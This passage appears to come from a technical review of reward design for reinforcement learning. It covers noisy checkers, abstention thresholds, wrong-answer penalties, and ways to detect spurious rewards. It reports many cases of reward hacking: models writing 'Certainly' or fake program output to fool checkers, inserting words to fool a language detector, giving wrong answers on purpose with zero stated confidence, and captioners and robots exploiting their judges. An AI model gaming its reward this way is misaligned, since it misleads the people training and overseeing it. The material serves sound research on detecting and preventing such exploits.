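
Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, and planted faults in an otherwise perfect checker. Some faults were random and others depended on what the model wrote. The table shows the share of new problems each model solved on a single attempt.

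| Fault in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage, with spurious rewards slightly worse for Qwen and missed rewards worse for OLMo. Repeatable errors were much more harmful. Both models learned to begin with "Certainly" and then mostly did the arithmetic, but they stopped improving once nearly every answer earned a reward. When the rewarded word was "python", they wrote something resembling a program and made up its output.

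Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how common a behaviour is before training and how strongly it is associated with correct answers. They measure the second factor by averaging the weights a perfect checker would give to outputs containing a phrase. A positive average means outputs with the phrase are better than usual. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted anything containing a particular three-word phrase. Four examples show the pattern.

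| Phrase accepted by the checker | Share of outputs before training | Average weight from a perfect checker | Share correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

The phrase "Reason step by" appears in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers, but it was rarer and disappeared before the model could exploit it. The other two phrases accompanied correct working, so they spread without destroying performance, but they left the checker unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

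The error rate before training poorly predicted these outcomes. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues accepted wrong answers close to the correct one, then halved the accepted range to cover only answers on one side. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but the trained models did worse, probably because they learned to overshoot or undershoot. Outcomes also depended on the model being trained, since an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python" was unaffected by the fault that had ruined the base model.

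A shortcut can become harmless even if it is still sometimes rewarded. When the checker accepted outputs containing "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. At 80%, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse. Correct answers always earned a reward in these runs, so they remained the better option. The aim for an abstention threshold is likewise to reward shortcuts clearly less often than supported outputs. A threshold that lowers both rates equally does not achieve this.

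Missed rewards can also change behaviour if they follow a pattern. Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and eventually did well. OLMo fooled the language detector by inserting repeated English words. In a question-answering reward, a learner might adopt whatever style makes the answering model more confident. That helps if the style makes the evidence clearer, as with EAGER's preference for direct routes. But if the threshold rejects every output for some type of question, the learner has no rewards from which to learn about that type.

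### Persistent errors without a general trick

Some reward errors are persistent but still hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared training on the ordinary tests, about three per programming task, with training on a replacement set of about 105 per task. A wrong program that passes the ordinary tests will pass them every time, so its reward is not random noise. Yet these mistaken rewards barely affected performance on new tasks.

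The share of rewards that went to wrong programs hardly changed during training, going from 14.5% to 15.2% for the main model. Most of the errors came from a minority of tasks. On tasks that a check before training had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger test set, compared with 2.1% on the others. The untrained models already wrote similar wrong programs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the models to make more of them.

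One likely reason is that a mistake that passes the tests for one task doesn't help on the next. In the task-specific error pattern that produced the most spurious rewards, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. By contrast, "Certainly" works on every arithmetic problem. The experiment used small models and 400 training steps, though there was still no growth when training continued to 800 steps. A larger model trained for longer might still find a trick that works across tasks.

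The number of harmful rewards was also lower than it first appeared. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set, only about 48% were confirmed to be wrong. Many of the rest failed because of faults in the additional tests, such as inputs that the task did not allow. A stricter check can reject good outputs, so a threshold set to match its results may be stricter than necessary.

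### When guessing is noise and when it is learnable

A guess behaves like random noise when the learner can't change the guess's chance of success. If the answering model picks one of six colours and gets one attempt, every unsupported trajectory has a one-in-six chance. The theory of Rad and colleagues then applies reasonably well, and missing many earned rewards to remove the last few guesses harms GRPO more than it helps.

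A frozen answering model's guesses may follow a pattern, such as answering "red" whenever the agent walks left. If the hidden colour varies between tasks, walking left helps only when the colour happens to be red, so the effect should average out. This resembles the leaky tests, where each error belonged to a particular task. The comparison does not hold if training repeats a few tasks so often that the learner can memorise what works in each.

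Guessing becomes learnable when the same behaviour raises the chance of success across many tasks. Wandering does this if the answering model makes a new guess at every step. So does looking around a room to rule out colours, or adding every plausible detail to a caption. Training can reinforce all of these behaviours even if Youden's index is high at the start.

The necessary threshold depends on how confident the learnable guesses are. A threshold of 0.6 on the answer's probability would prevent rewards for both blind guesses and guesses between two boxes, however many steps the agent took. Complete elimination requires a different score, such as the gain over the starting scene.

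Learnable guesses are most dangerous early in training, because an untrained agent wanders in nearly every episode. Its few successes are also likely to score low, so a threshold just above the scores of the guesses is safer at that stage than no threshold or a very strict one.

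## When the model being trained gives the answers

So far, the answering model has been separate from the learner, so a designer could withhold the reward when that model's score for an answer fell below a threshold. A language model trained on factual questions or puzzles gives the answers itself, and training changes its confidence. If the reward required a stated confidence above 0.8, the model could learn to state 0.9 every time. The scoring therefore has to set the threshold by making declining the better choice whenever the model is likely to be wrong.

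### Why right/wrong scoring encourages guessing

If a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Lowering the score for both wrong answers and abstentions to −1 doesn't change this, because abstaining still scores the same as being wrong. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with this second scoring rule, and the model soon almost stopped abstaining.

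### A penalty for wrong answers

The usual remedy is a three-way score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then scores

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

on average, which is positive when *p* > λ/(1 + λ). This is the earlier break-even rule, with the penalty in place of the estimated harm. With λ = 4 the threshold is 0.8. A model that is 70% sure would average 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 by answering, so it should decline. At 90% it would average 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = +0.5, so it should answer.

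To get a chosen threshold *t*, the designer sets the penalty for a wrong answer to λ = *t*/(1 − *t*). Multiplying all three scores by 1 − *t* leaves the best decisions unchanged and gives 1 − *t* for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t* for a wrong one. For *t* = 0.8, answering then scores −0.1 on average with a 0.7 chance of being right and +0.1 with a 0.9 chance, so the model should still abstain in the first case and answer in the second. The rescaled penalty also stays below 1, whereas λ is 9 at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. The standard deduction of 1/(*k* − 1) in multiple-choice tests with *k* options implies a threshold of only 1/*k*.

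Wei and colleagues used λ = 1, which implies a threshold of 0.5. On four sets of questions with retrieved documents, Llama trained with right/wrong scoring averaged 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong. With the three-way score, it averaged 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. That is about 8 fewer right answers and about 29 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions.

The three-way score is older than today's language models. Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019), in *Learning When Not to Answer*, trained an agent to answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. When they rewarded "no answer" as highly as a right answer, the agent learned to give it every time. They settled on rewards of 10 for a right answer, 0 for "no answer" and −0.1 for a wrong one. On a public dataset, the agent then declined over 40% of questions and got 40.11% of the rest right,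 compared with 24.75% for an agent that always answered. Its share of right answers across all questions was only 1.3 percentage points lower than that agent's.

These scores imply a threshold of 1% (0.1/10.1), far too low to explain so many refusals unless the agent had almost no chance of getting those questions right. When Godin and colleagues lowered the reward for a right answer to 0.625, the threshold rose to only 14%, yet the agent answered almost nothing. A likely reason is that an untrained agent rarely finds the right path, so answering loses points at first and the agent learns to decline before it learns to answer.

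### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty, λ, to see how far it controls abstention. They call the method Reinforced Hesitation. In the main experiment they trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The copies differed almost only in λ, which ranged from 0 to 20.

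With no penalty (λ = 0), the model almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, it declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. Errors reportedly fell below 2% at these settings, but the reported 95% accuracy on answered puzzles at λ = 1 implies an error rate nearer 4%. Errors were below 1% at λ = 10, and at λ = 20 the model declined every puzzle.

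They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on difficult problems from the MATH benchmark. Three figures in the table are calculated from the others: the abstention rate at λ = 1, the share right at λ = 10, and the middle figure in the last column.

| Penalty λ | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% | 88.6% |
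| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 93% |
| 10 | 91% | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A model can average 93% while still answering some questions on which it has little chance, so the last column doesn't show whether the models followed their thresholds. The answers lost between rows are more informative. Moving from λ = 0 to λ = 1 removed about 1 right answer and 5 wrong ones per hundred questions, so only 16% of the lost answers were right, well below the new threshold of 50%. Moving from 1 to 10 removed about 25 right answers and 3.5 wrong ones, an accuracy of 88%, which lies between the two thresholds as it should. The comparison is imprecise because each row is a separately trained model and the models may have declined different questions, but it suggests that the penalties worked roughly as intended.

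The second step also loses many right answers, seven for each error avoided. That is worthwhile at a penalty of 10, but not at 5, where the model trained with λ = 1 would score higher.

Asking a model again after it abstains weakens the threshold. When the puzzle model trained with λ = 1 declined to answer, Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the question up to 64 times and kept the first answer. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, but wrong and malformed answers together rose from 3% to 7%. EAGER also repeats questions, so it carries the same risk.

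### One model, several thresholds

Stating the threshold in the prompt would avoid the expense of training a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 existing models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when their error rates were above 10%. Newer models may do better. Training one model on MATH with the penalty in its prompt helped a little. Its abstention rate rose by 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 percentage points across the separately trained models.

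Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested requested thresholds more directly in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a threshold *t* of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90 in the prompt, scoring right answers 1 − *t*, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −*t*. A control version was trained on the same prompts, but its reward always used 0.75. They also trained a separate selector to estimate the probability that each of the unchanged original model's answers was right, and showed an answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. The table gives averages for two thresholds not used in training, 0.65 and 0.85, on 2,000 questions from the TriviaQA dataset.

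| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Trained, reward follows the threshold | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Trained, reward fixed at 0.75 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 |
| Original model with a learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

Training made the model much more cautious but barely responsive to the requested threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by 2.03 percentage points, compared with 2.23 points in the control. The small response therefore came from the wording of the prompt, not the matching reward. The difference in score between the two trained versions is inconclusive because it varied widely over three training runs. With the selector, the same threshold increase cut the share answered from about 41% to 21%.

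Subtracting the group's average reward can remove the threshold's effect on training. If every response in a group is an answer, right ones score 1 − *t* and wrong ones −*t*. The difference between them is always 1, so *t* has no effect on the weights. As Terven and colleagues point out, the threshold affects the comparison only when a group contains both answers and abstentions.

According to He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, GRPO further hides the size of the penalty by dividing by the standard deviation. If half a group is wrong and half abstains, wrong answers get a weight of −1 and abstentions get +1, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 9. Most groups in their training runs contained only one or two different rewards, which explains why an earlier attempt to train one model for many thresholds had failed.

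Their method, RLEC, removes the division. Without it, large penalties dominate training, so RLEC multiplies the scores 1, 0 and −*t*/(1 − *t*) by (1 − *t*)*ᵇ* and raises *b* from 0 to 1 during training, which moves the model from the strong penalties to the bounded version. As the requested threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, Qwen3-4B-Base declined more questions, from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered, averaged over eight benchmarks, rose from 68% to 81%. The model therefore responded to the requested threshold, but at 0.9 its accuracy was still below 90%.

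When He and colleagues kept *b* at 1 throughout, the model hardly distinguished the thresholds. Terven and colleagues used the same scores and also didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the two results agree. The two versions of the three-way score imply the same best decision, but one trains a model better than the other.

### When the model stops answering

A model can also learn to decline questions it would have answered correctly. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. At λ = 4, answering an easy question averages +0.75 and answering a hard one averages −3.75, so the best policy answers only the easy half. But early training may adjust the model's general tendency to answer both kinds of question. Because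 answering everything averages −1.5, training lowers that tendency, and the model starts declining easy questions too.

The learning signal then fades. Let *P* be the probability of answering and *v* the internal score that determines it, with *P* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). For a single question, training changes *v* at a rate proportional to

*P*(1 − *P*)[*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)],

where *m* is the average score for answering, *v*₀ is the starting value of *v*, and β is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. That penalty should pull the model back, but the factor *P*(1 − *P*) shrinks it along with the effect of the reward. At *P* = 0.008, both are about 3% as strong as at *P* = 0.5.

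Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy questions, which it mostly got right, and hard questions, which it mostly got wrong. On a separate set of 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. Yet when they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the median also collapsed within ten steps and stayed low for about 6,000 steps before recovering.

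The problem is hard to see in the reward curve, because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering. GRPO can also change the threshold at this stage. When answers are rare, a group usually contains at most one, and GRPO gives that answer a weight of the same size whatever the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 should give a threshold of 0.82, but it then acts like a penalty of 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5.

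If answering every question would earn a negative average score, a model can collapse into abstaining on almost everything, but it does not always do so. The MATH model with λ = 10 would have averaged about −0.25 by answering everything at 88.6% accuracy, yet it settled at abstaining on 34% of questions. The puzzle model with the same penalty declined 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but only 10% by step 300. TruthRL's milder penalty may have avoided the problem by keeping its average score positive.

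Some remedies change the training examples. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) addresses a model that answers from supplied documents and can earn an easy reward by declining whenever they look imperfect. It adds irrelevant material to documents that contain the answer, so that the model has to answer from untidy evidence. EAGER's noisy demonstrations serve a similar purpose. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, reward "No Answer" only on questions labelled as unanswerable. This removes the incentive to decline other questions, but wrong answers carry no penalty, so a model that recognises a question as answerable still has an incentive to guess.

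Che and colleagues take the decision to abstain out of training. Their model answers every question and reports a confidence *c*, and the designer applies the threshold afterwards. The reward is

α × (1 if right, otherwise 0) + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²,

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards honest confidence, and α should be above 1 so that accuracy also pays. Without the α term, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages at most 0.79, but it can score 1 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, report that models do exploit poorly designed confidence rewards in this way on practical datasets.

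With this reward, the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small classifier estimated the model's confidence from its internal activity, so the result may not carry over to confidence the model states in words.

In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) trained the model's stated confidence. Their method, CARE, sorts answers to many questions by confidence and finds the cut-off that keeps the most answers within a chosen error rate. It then rewards right answers above the cut-off and wrong answers below it. In mathematics, the share of questions the model could answer with at most 5% errors was 42.4% with CARE and 0.8% with a reward that scored each confidence separately. This measure exaggerates the gap, because a few confident errors can bring that share close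 to zero. Averaged over all cut-offs, the error rate fell from 19.3% to 12.5%. A separate classifier that judged the answers of an ordinarily trained model reached 12.8%.

### What applies to a frozen answering model

A frozen answering model doesn't learn from penalties, and stating them in its prompt seems to have little effect. But the designer can set the same threshold on the model's scores, much as Terven and colleagues did with their selector, and change it without retraining. Right/wrong scoring is also less dangerous with a frozen model, because it can't learn to guess more often.

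Passing the penalty on to the learner could make it stop exploring, much as a language model can stop answering. Suppose an agent lost 4 points whenever the answering model named the wrong colour. An untrained agent rarely provides clear evidence, so it would often lose points, and it could avoid this by standing still until the answering model declined to answer. If wrong answers and abstentions both earn zero, the agent has no such reason to stand still.

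Penalties also don't show a model how accurate it is. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, the smaller RLEC model was right only 4.75% of the time when it had to answer. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the requested thresholds by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 after right/wrong training. Its overall score was higher because it declined more often, but it was hardly better at choosing which questions to decline. The selector had a similar problem on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, where its average score was −0.012, slightly worse than declining everything. A frozen model's scores can fail in the same way on unfamiliar evidence.

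Even a model with accurate self-knowledge would be rewarded for answering by elimination, because a right answer incurs no penalty. In the room with a single red box, a model that is 99% sure of "red" gets an average reward of 0.95 when the penalty λ is 4, and still gets 0.49 when λ is 50. That reward is fair for a model solving puzzles, since its reasoning is sound, but spurious for an agent that has not touched the box.

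## Checking the reward before and during training

Before training, a designer can show the answering model evidence that should earn no reward and count how often that evidence earns one anyway. The designer runs the simplest tests first, because a question the model can answer from an empty caption will usually fail the later tests too.

### Six tests before training

Each test uses the reward's own questions and threshold.

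| Test | What the answering model receives | Result from a sound reward | Fault that a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | The question with an empty caption or trajectory | Abstention | The wording, the options or background knowledge give the answer away |
| Starting scene only | The opening view, with a motionless agent for the length of a normal episode | Abstention | The answer was available before the agent acted |
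| Evidence from another goal | A competent trajectory or caption that does not support the known answer | No reward | Partial matches, or anything that looks like success, earn a reward |
| Single candidate | A room with only one box, in which the agent does something else | Abstention | The model answers by elimination |
| Altered evidence | A supporting output with one detail changed, so that "blue" is true instead of "red" | The answer "blue", which earns nothing | The answer does not depend on the detail that should settle it |
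| Second answering model | The learner's ordinary outputs, scored by a model from another family | Rewards for mostly the same outputs | The reward depends on quirks of one model |

A reward function that never gave any credit would pass the first four tests. The designer therefore also needs to test outputs that do support the answer, including clumsy ones, to measure how many of them wrongly get no credit because of the threshold.

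The no-evidence test can expose badly chosen wrong options. *LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe charts of time series, such as a river's flow over several months. An answering model reads the description and picks the matching series from four printed as numbers. When the three wrong options were made by shuffling, reversing or splicing the true series, the answering model picked the true one 72.5% of the time without the description, compared with 25% for guessing. *LineupRL* therefore used real series with a similar average, spread, minimum and maximum as the wrong options.

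The starting-scene and single-candidate tests overlap, but ordinary rooms may rarely contain just one box. If 2% of them do, a sample of 100 starting scenes has a 13% chance of including no single-box rooms, so building such rooms on purpose is safer.

For the third test, the most useful evidence is nearly right. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and sometimes opened the upper one. The reward model Robometer gave a random success a higher score than a random failure 85% of the time, which looks good. When the failure was a wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure:

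*A* = λ*A*₁ + (1 − λ)*A*₂,

where λ is the share of failures with the wrong drawer, *A*₁ is the figure for those failures and *A*₂ is the figure for the rest. About 17% of failures were of the first kind, so *A*₂ must have been about 91%. Most of the other failures were attempts that achieved little, and they hid the problem because they were easy to reject.

Altering the evidence in a caption can be as simple as replacing "red frisbee" with "blue frisbee", if nothing else in the caption reveals the old colour. For video, Luo and colleagues re-rendered each attempt with every object not named in the instruction back in its starting position, which removes any high score that came from moving the wrong drawer.

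A second answering model helps most once training has begun, because the learner may by then have found tricks that work on the first. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a model that learned to get high scores from a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, by writing very long replies, repeating lines and putting several alternative replies in parentheses. All these tricks worked less well on Claude-4.5-Opus. But two models can share a fault. When Luo and colleagues used RoboReward-8B instead of Robometer, training increased wrong-drawer failures by about as much as it had with Robometer.

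### How many cases a check needs

If the true rate of spurious rewards is *u*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on *u* of about 3/*n*. If a test of 100 cases, the size of EAGER's check for guessing, yields no spurious rewards, the upper bound is about 3%.

That can be far too high early in training. Suppose that 1% of outputs support the answer and the threshold accepts 90% of those. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 support the answer and earn 90 rewards. At a spurious rate of 3%, the other 9,900 earn 297 rewards. Reward precision is then 90/387, or 23%, so more than three-quarters of the rewards could be spurious even after a perfect test result.

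| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the spurious rate | Precision at that bound, 1% of outputs supported | Precision at that bound, 10% supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 23% | 77% |
| 300 | 1% | 48% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 75% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 99% |

The designer needs about 1,300 clean, independent cases to rule out a precision below 80% when 1% of outputs are supported. Many frames from one episode count as little more than one case, because the answering model tends to make the same mistake on all of them.

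Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, tested a judge on 160 cases in which a simulated robot was supposed to put a cube in a tray but was still holding it above the rim. The judge never wrongly reported success. Because the cases came from only 40 scenes, Guan and colleagues counted scenes rather than cases and reported a cautious upper bound of 8.8% on the judge's error rate for such cases, at 97.5% confidence. Treating all 160 cases as independent would lower the bound to 2.3%.

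When supported outputs are rare, it is more efficient to label only rewarded outputs. In the example with 1% support, about 2,600 outputs produce 100 rewards, and a person has to label only those 100. If 80 are supported, the 95% interval for precision runs from about 71% to 87%. Measuring how often supported outputs receive no reward requires labels for some unrewarded outputs as well.

### Why a threshold that passed can fail later

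A calibration sample contains whatever the learner produced at the time. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more common, whether or not they deserve their scores. Many training methods also penalise the learner for moving away from its starting behaviour. With such a penalty, the best possible policy has a known form, which Luo and colleagues use:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β),

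where β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose 1% of outputs support the answer, and 90% of those earn a reward of 1. Another 1% use a shortcut that always earns this reward, and the remaining 98% earn nothing. With β at 0.2, a reward of 1 multiplies an output's weight by about 148. The shortcut then grows from 1% to 39% of outputs, and supported outputs from 1% to 35%. Among unsupported outputs, the spurious rate rises from 1% to 60%, although neither the answering model nor the threshold has changed.

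A random sample of 100 outputs from the untrained learner would have missed the shortcut 37% of the time. Labelling rewarded outputs would almost certainly have revealed it, because it accounted for about half of the rewards from the start.

Luo and colleagues use the same formula for a check that needs only the untrained robot's attempts. A type of failure should become more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. A wrong drawer scored lower on average than a success but far higher than the many attempts that achieved little, so training increased both successes and wrong drawers. In a second task, stacking one of two cubes, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong stacks. The share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. According to Luo and colleagues, the check predicted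 correctly in all nine studies where they tried it.

A checker's false-positive rate can rise quickly during training. In arithmetic experiments with planted faults, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted answers close to the correct one, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500. A first inspection halfway through training would have come about 200 steps after the rate reached that level.

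Drift can also occur when the learner never trains on the judge's verdicts. Guan and colleagues trained a simulated robot only on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successful, while a fixed judge assessed attempts from a low camera's view. Training raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. The judge also accepted a larger share of the failures in which the robot was still holding the cube, 50.0% compared with 31.1% before training. After training, more of these failures had the cube below the tray's rim, where the camera could not see the gap beneath it. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 failures with the cube held below the rim. An earlier diagnosis had found no blind spot in this setting, but all its examples of a held cube were above the rim.

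The drift did little harm in this case because failures had become rare, and the share of all attempts in which the judge accepted a held cube fell from 5.0% to 0.9%. But the false-positive rate for even one narrow type of failure can change by half or more during training, so a rate measured before training does not reliably predict later rates.

A threshold doesn't always become less effective during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that the share of spurious rewards stayed about the same in its code experiments, and that a check before training predicted which tasks would produce them. The check sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the ordinary tests but failed the larger set. This count had a correlation of 0.80 with the number of spurious rewards per task during training. A similar check should work for question-answering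 rewards when the errors are limited to particular questions. It will be less useful if the learner can find a trick that works on every question.

### What learners have exploited

In the drawer experiments, training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training with the simulator's own record of success raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, so the reward model was responsible for most of the increase in wrong drawers. Wrong drawers also rose on a physical robot, from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%. Luo and colleagues noticed the problem because they classified failures by which drawer had moved, whereas someone who tracked only success would have seen steady improvement.

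Other robots have learned to collect rewards without succeeding. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model gave a yes-or-no reward for an assembly task, and often gave a yes too early. The agent's reward rose throughout training, but its true success stayed at zero. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains a video model to reward robots, reports the same pattern when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini provide the reward. Typical errors included giving credit when an object was close to its target or lined up with it. Both papers found the problem by comparing the model's outputs with true success.

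Captioners have exploited gaps in the questions used to reward them. In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded captions for answering questions about an image. Late in training, the captions became markedly less accurate while the reward was still rising, because the captioner had learned to add invented details that no question covered. Tang and colleagues noticed this by splitting each caption into small claims and having a model check every claim against the image. The loss of precision in the *CapRL++* video captions, described earlier, may have a similar cause.

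Questions can also be too weak to teach much. Zhang and colleagues tried a reward in the style of *CapRL* on their charts, and it made their captioner worse. On one benchmark, other models matched its captions to the right series 44.8% of the time, down from 55.0% before training. Only 28% of the model-written questions passed a check against the data, and most of those only asked when the series was highest or lowest. The example caption they print lists many time positions but no values, which probably suited the questions well.

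Image generators show a related problem. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator using a judge that scored whether images matched their prompts. The judge's scores rose, but several measures of visual quality fell, and the images contained duplicated limbs and distorted objects. On 202 pairs of images labelled by people, the judge scored the image without such faults higher 39 times, the faulty image higher 14 times, and both equally 149 times. The trained generator still scored higher than the original for realism on a separate benchmark, by 0.475 to 0.355.

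The rewards in this last case were not necessarily spurious in the sense used here, since a picture of a distorted tennis racket may well support the answer "yes" to "Is there a tennis racket?". An abstention threshold would not help, because the problem is the question itself.

### What to watch during training

Four measurements can reveal most of these problems while training is still under way.

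| Measurement | Expected course | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | High at first, then falling as success rises | A fall without more success suggests a shortcut; a rate stuck near 100% suggests too strict a threshold |
| Step of the first reward | Soon after the action that settles the answer | A reward before that action suggests elimination or a guess |
| Precision on newly labelled outputs | Steady or rising | A fall suggests that a shortcut is spreading |
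| Gap between reward and independently measured success | Small, with both rising | Reward rising alone suggests exploitation; neither rising suggests too weak a signal |

The abstention rate is the easiest measure to record, but it can fall for two reasons: the evidence has improved, or the learner has found a way to provoke confident answers from the answering model. Comparing the abstention rate with success usually shows which is responsible. For captions, a falling abstention rate together with rapidly growing length suggests that the captioner is listing possible answers.

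The timing of the first reward is especially informative for agents, because a simulator can count, without human labels, every reward for "red" that comes before the agent first touches the red ball. Late rewards are harder to interpret, because if they become more common as episodes grow longer, the agent may be getting extra guesses by wandering or may be attempting harder tasks.

Measuring precision requires fresh labels because the old ones describe outputs the learner may no longer produce. Sorting the failures by type also helps, since an average can hide a type that is becoming more common. Guan and colleagues recommend keeping test cases close to the border between success and failure, such as a cube held just below the rim, even when the learner rarely produces them.

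*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the gap between the reward and a trusted check, along with the rate of newly rewarded failures. *SOLE-R1* uses this comparison to distinguish two kinds of failed training. If judged success is high but the robot is failing, the learner is exploiting the reward. If judged and actual success are both low, the reward is probably too flat or noisy to learn from. *SOLE-R1*'s failures were more often of the second kind, which calls for a more lenient or more detailed reward, not a stricter threshold.

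A small gap doesn't prove that a reward is sound. In the drawer task, Robometer's average score rose by 0.137 when the robot trained on the ordinary Robometer reward and by 0.127 when it trained on the re-rendered version, and success rose in both cases. Only the count of wrong drawers clearly distinguished the two, rising 10.9 points with the ordinary reward and 1.9 with the re-rendered one.

A very high reward can itself be a warning sign. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their carefully matched wrong options with random ones, the training reward rose but the captions got worse. A caption could earn the reward by giving the rough level of the series, so describing its shape earned little extra.

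### Repairing the reward

When a check fails, the designer first labels some of the learner's recent outputs to see whether supported answers still score higher than the shortcut. If they do, the designer can refit the threshold to the new scores and then measure precision on a separate sample. If the shortcut scores as high, no threshold will separate the two, and the designer has to change the answering model or the questions.

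Developers can also use the labelled outputs to retrain the answering model. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their video judge on labelled attempts by their robot, which gave the judge examples of that robot's mistakes. They did this only in the first round of training. The robot's mistakes change as it improves, so repeating the fine-tuning in later rounds would be safer.

Shortcuts are a good source of hard mismatched pairs. If the agent has learned to stop as soon as it sees a single red box, the designer can add such trajectories to the answering model's training data with the label "no answer". The designer should also add successful trajectories from similar rooms, or the model may learn to decline whenever a room contains one box.

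When the fault is well understood, changing the evidence used to compute the reward may work better than retraining. With the re-rendered frames, Robometer no longer gave credit for moving the wrong drawer. Success rose by 14.1 points, slightly more than with the simulator's own record, and the physical robot moved the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% under the ordinary reward. The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can redraw the scene.

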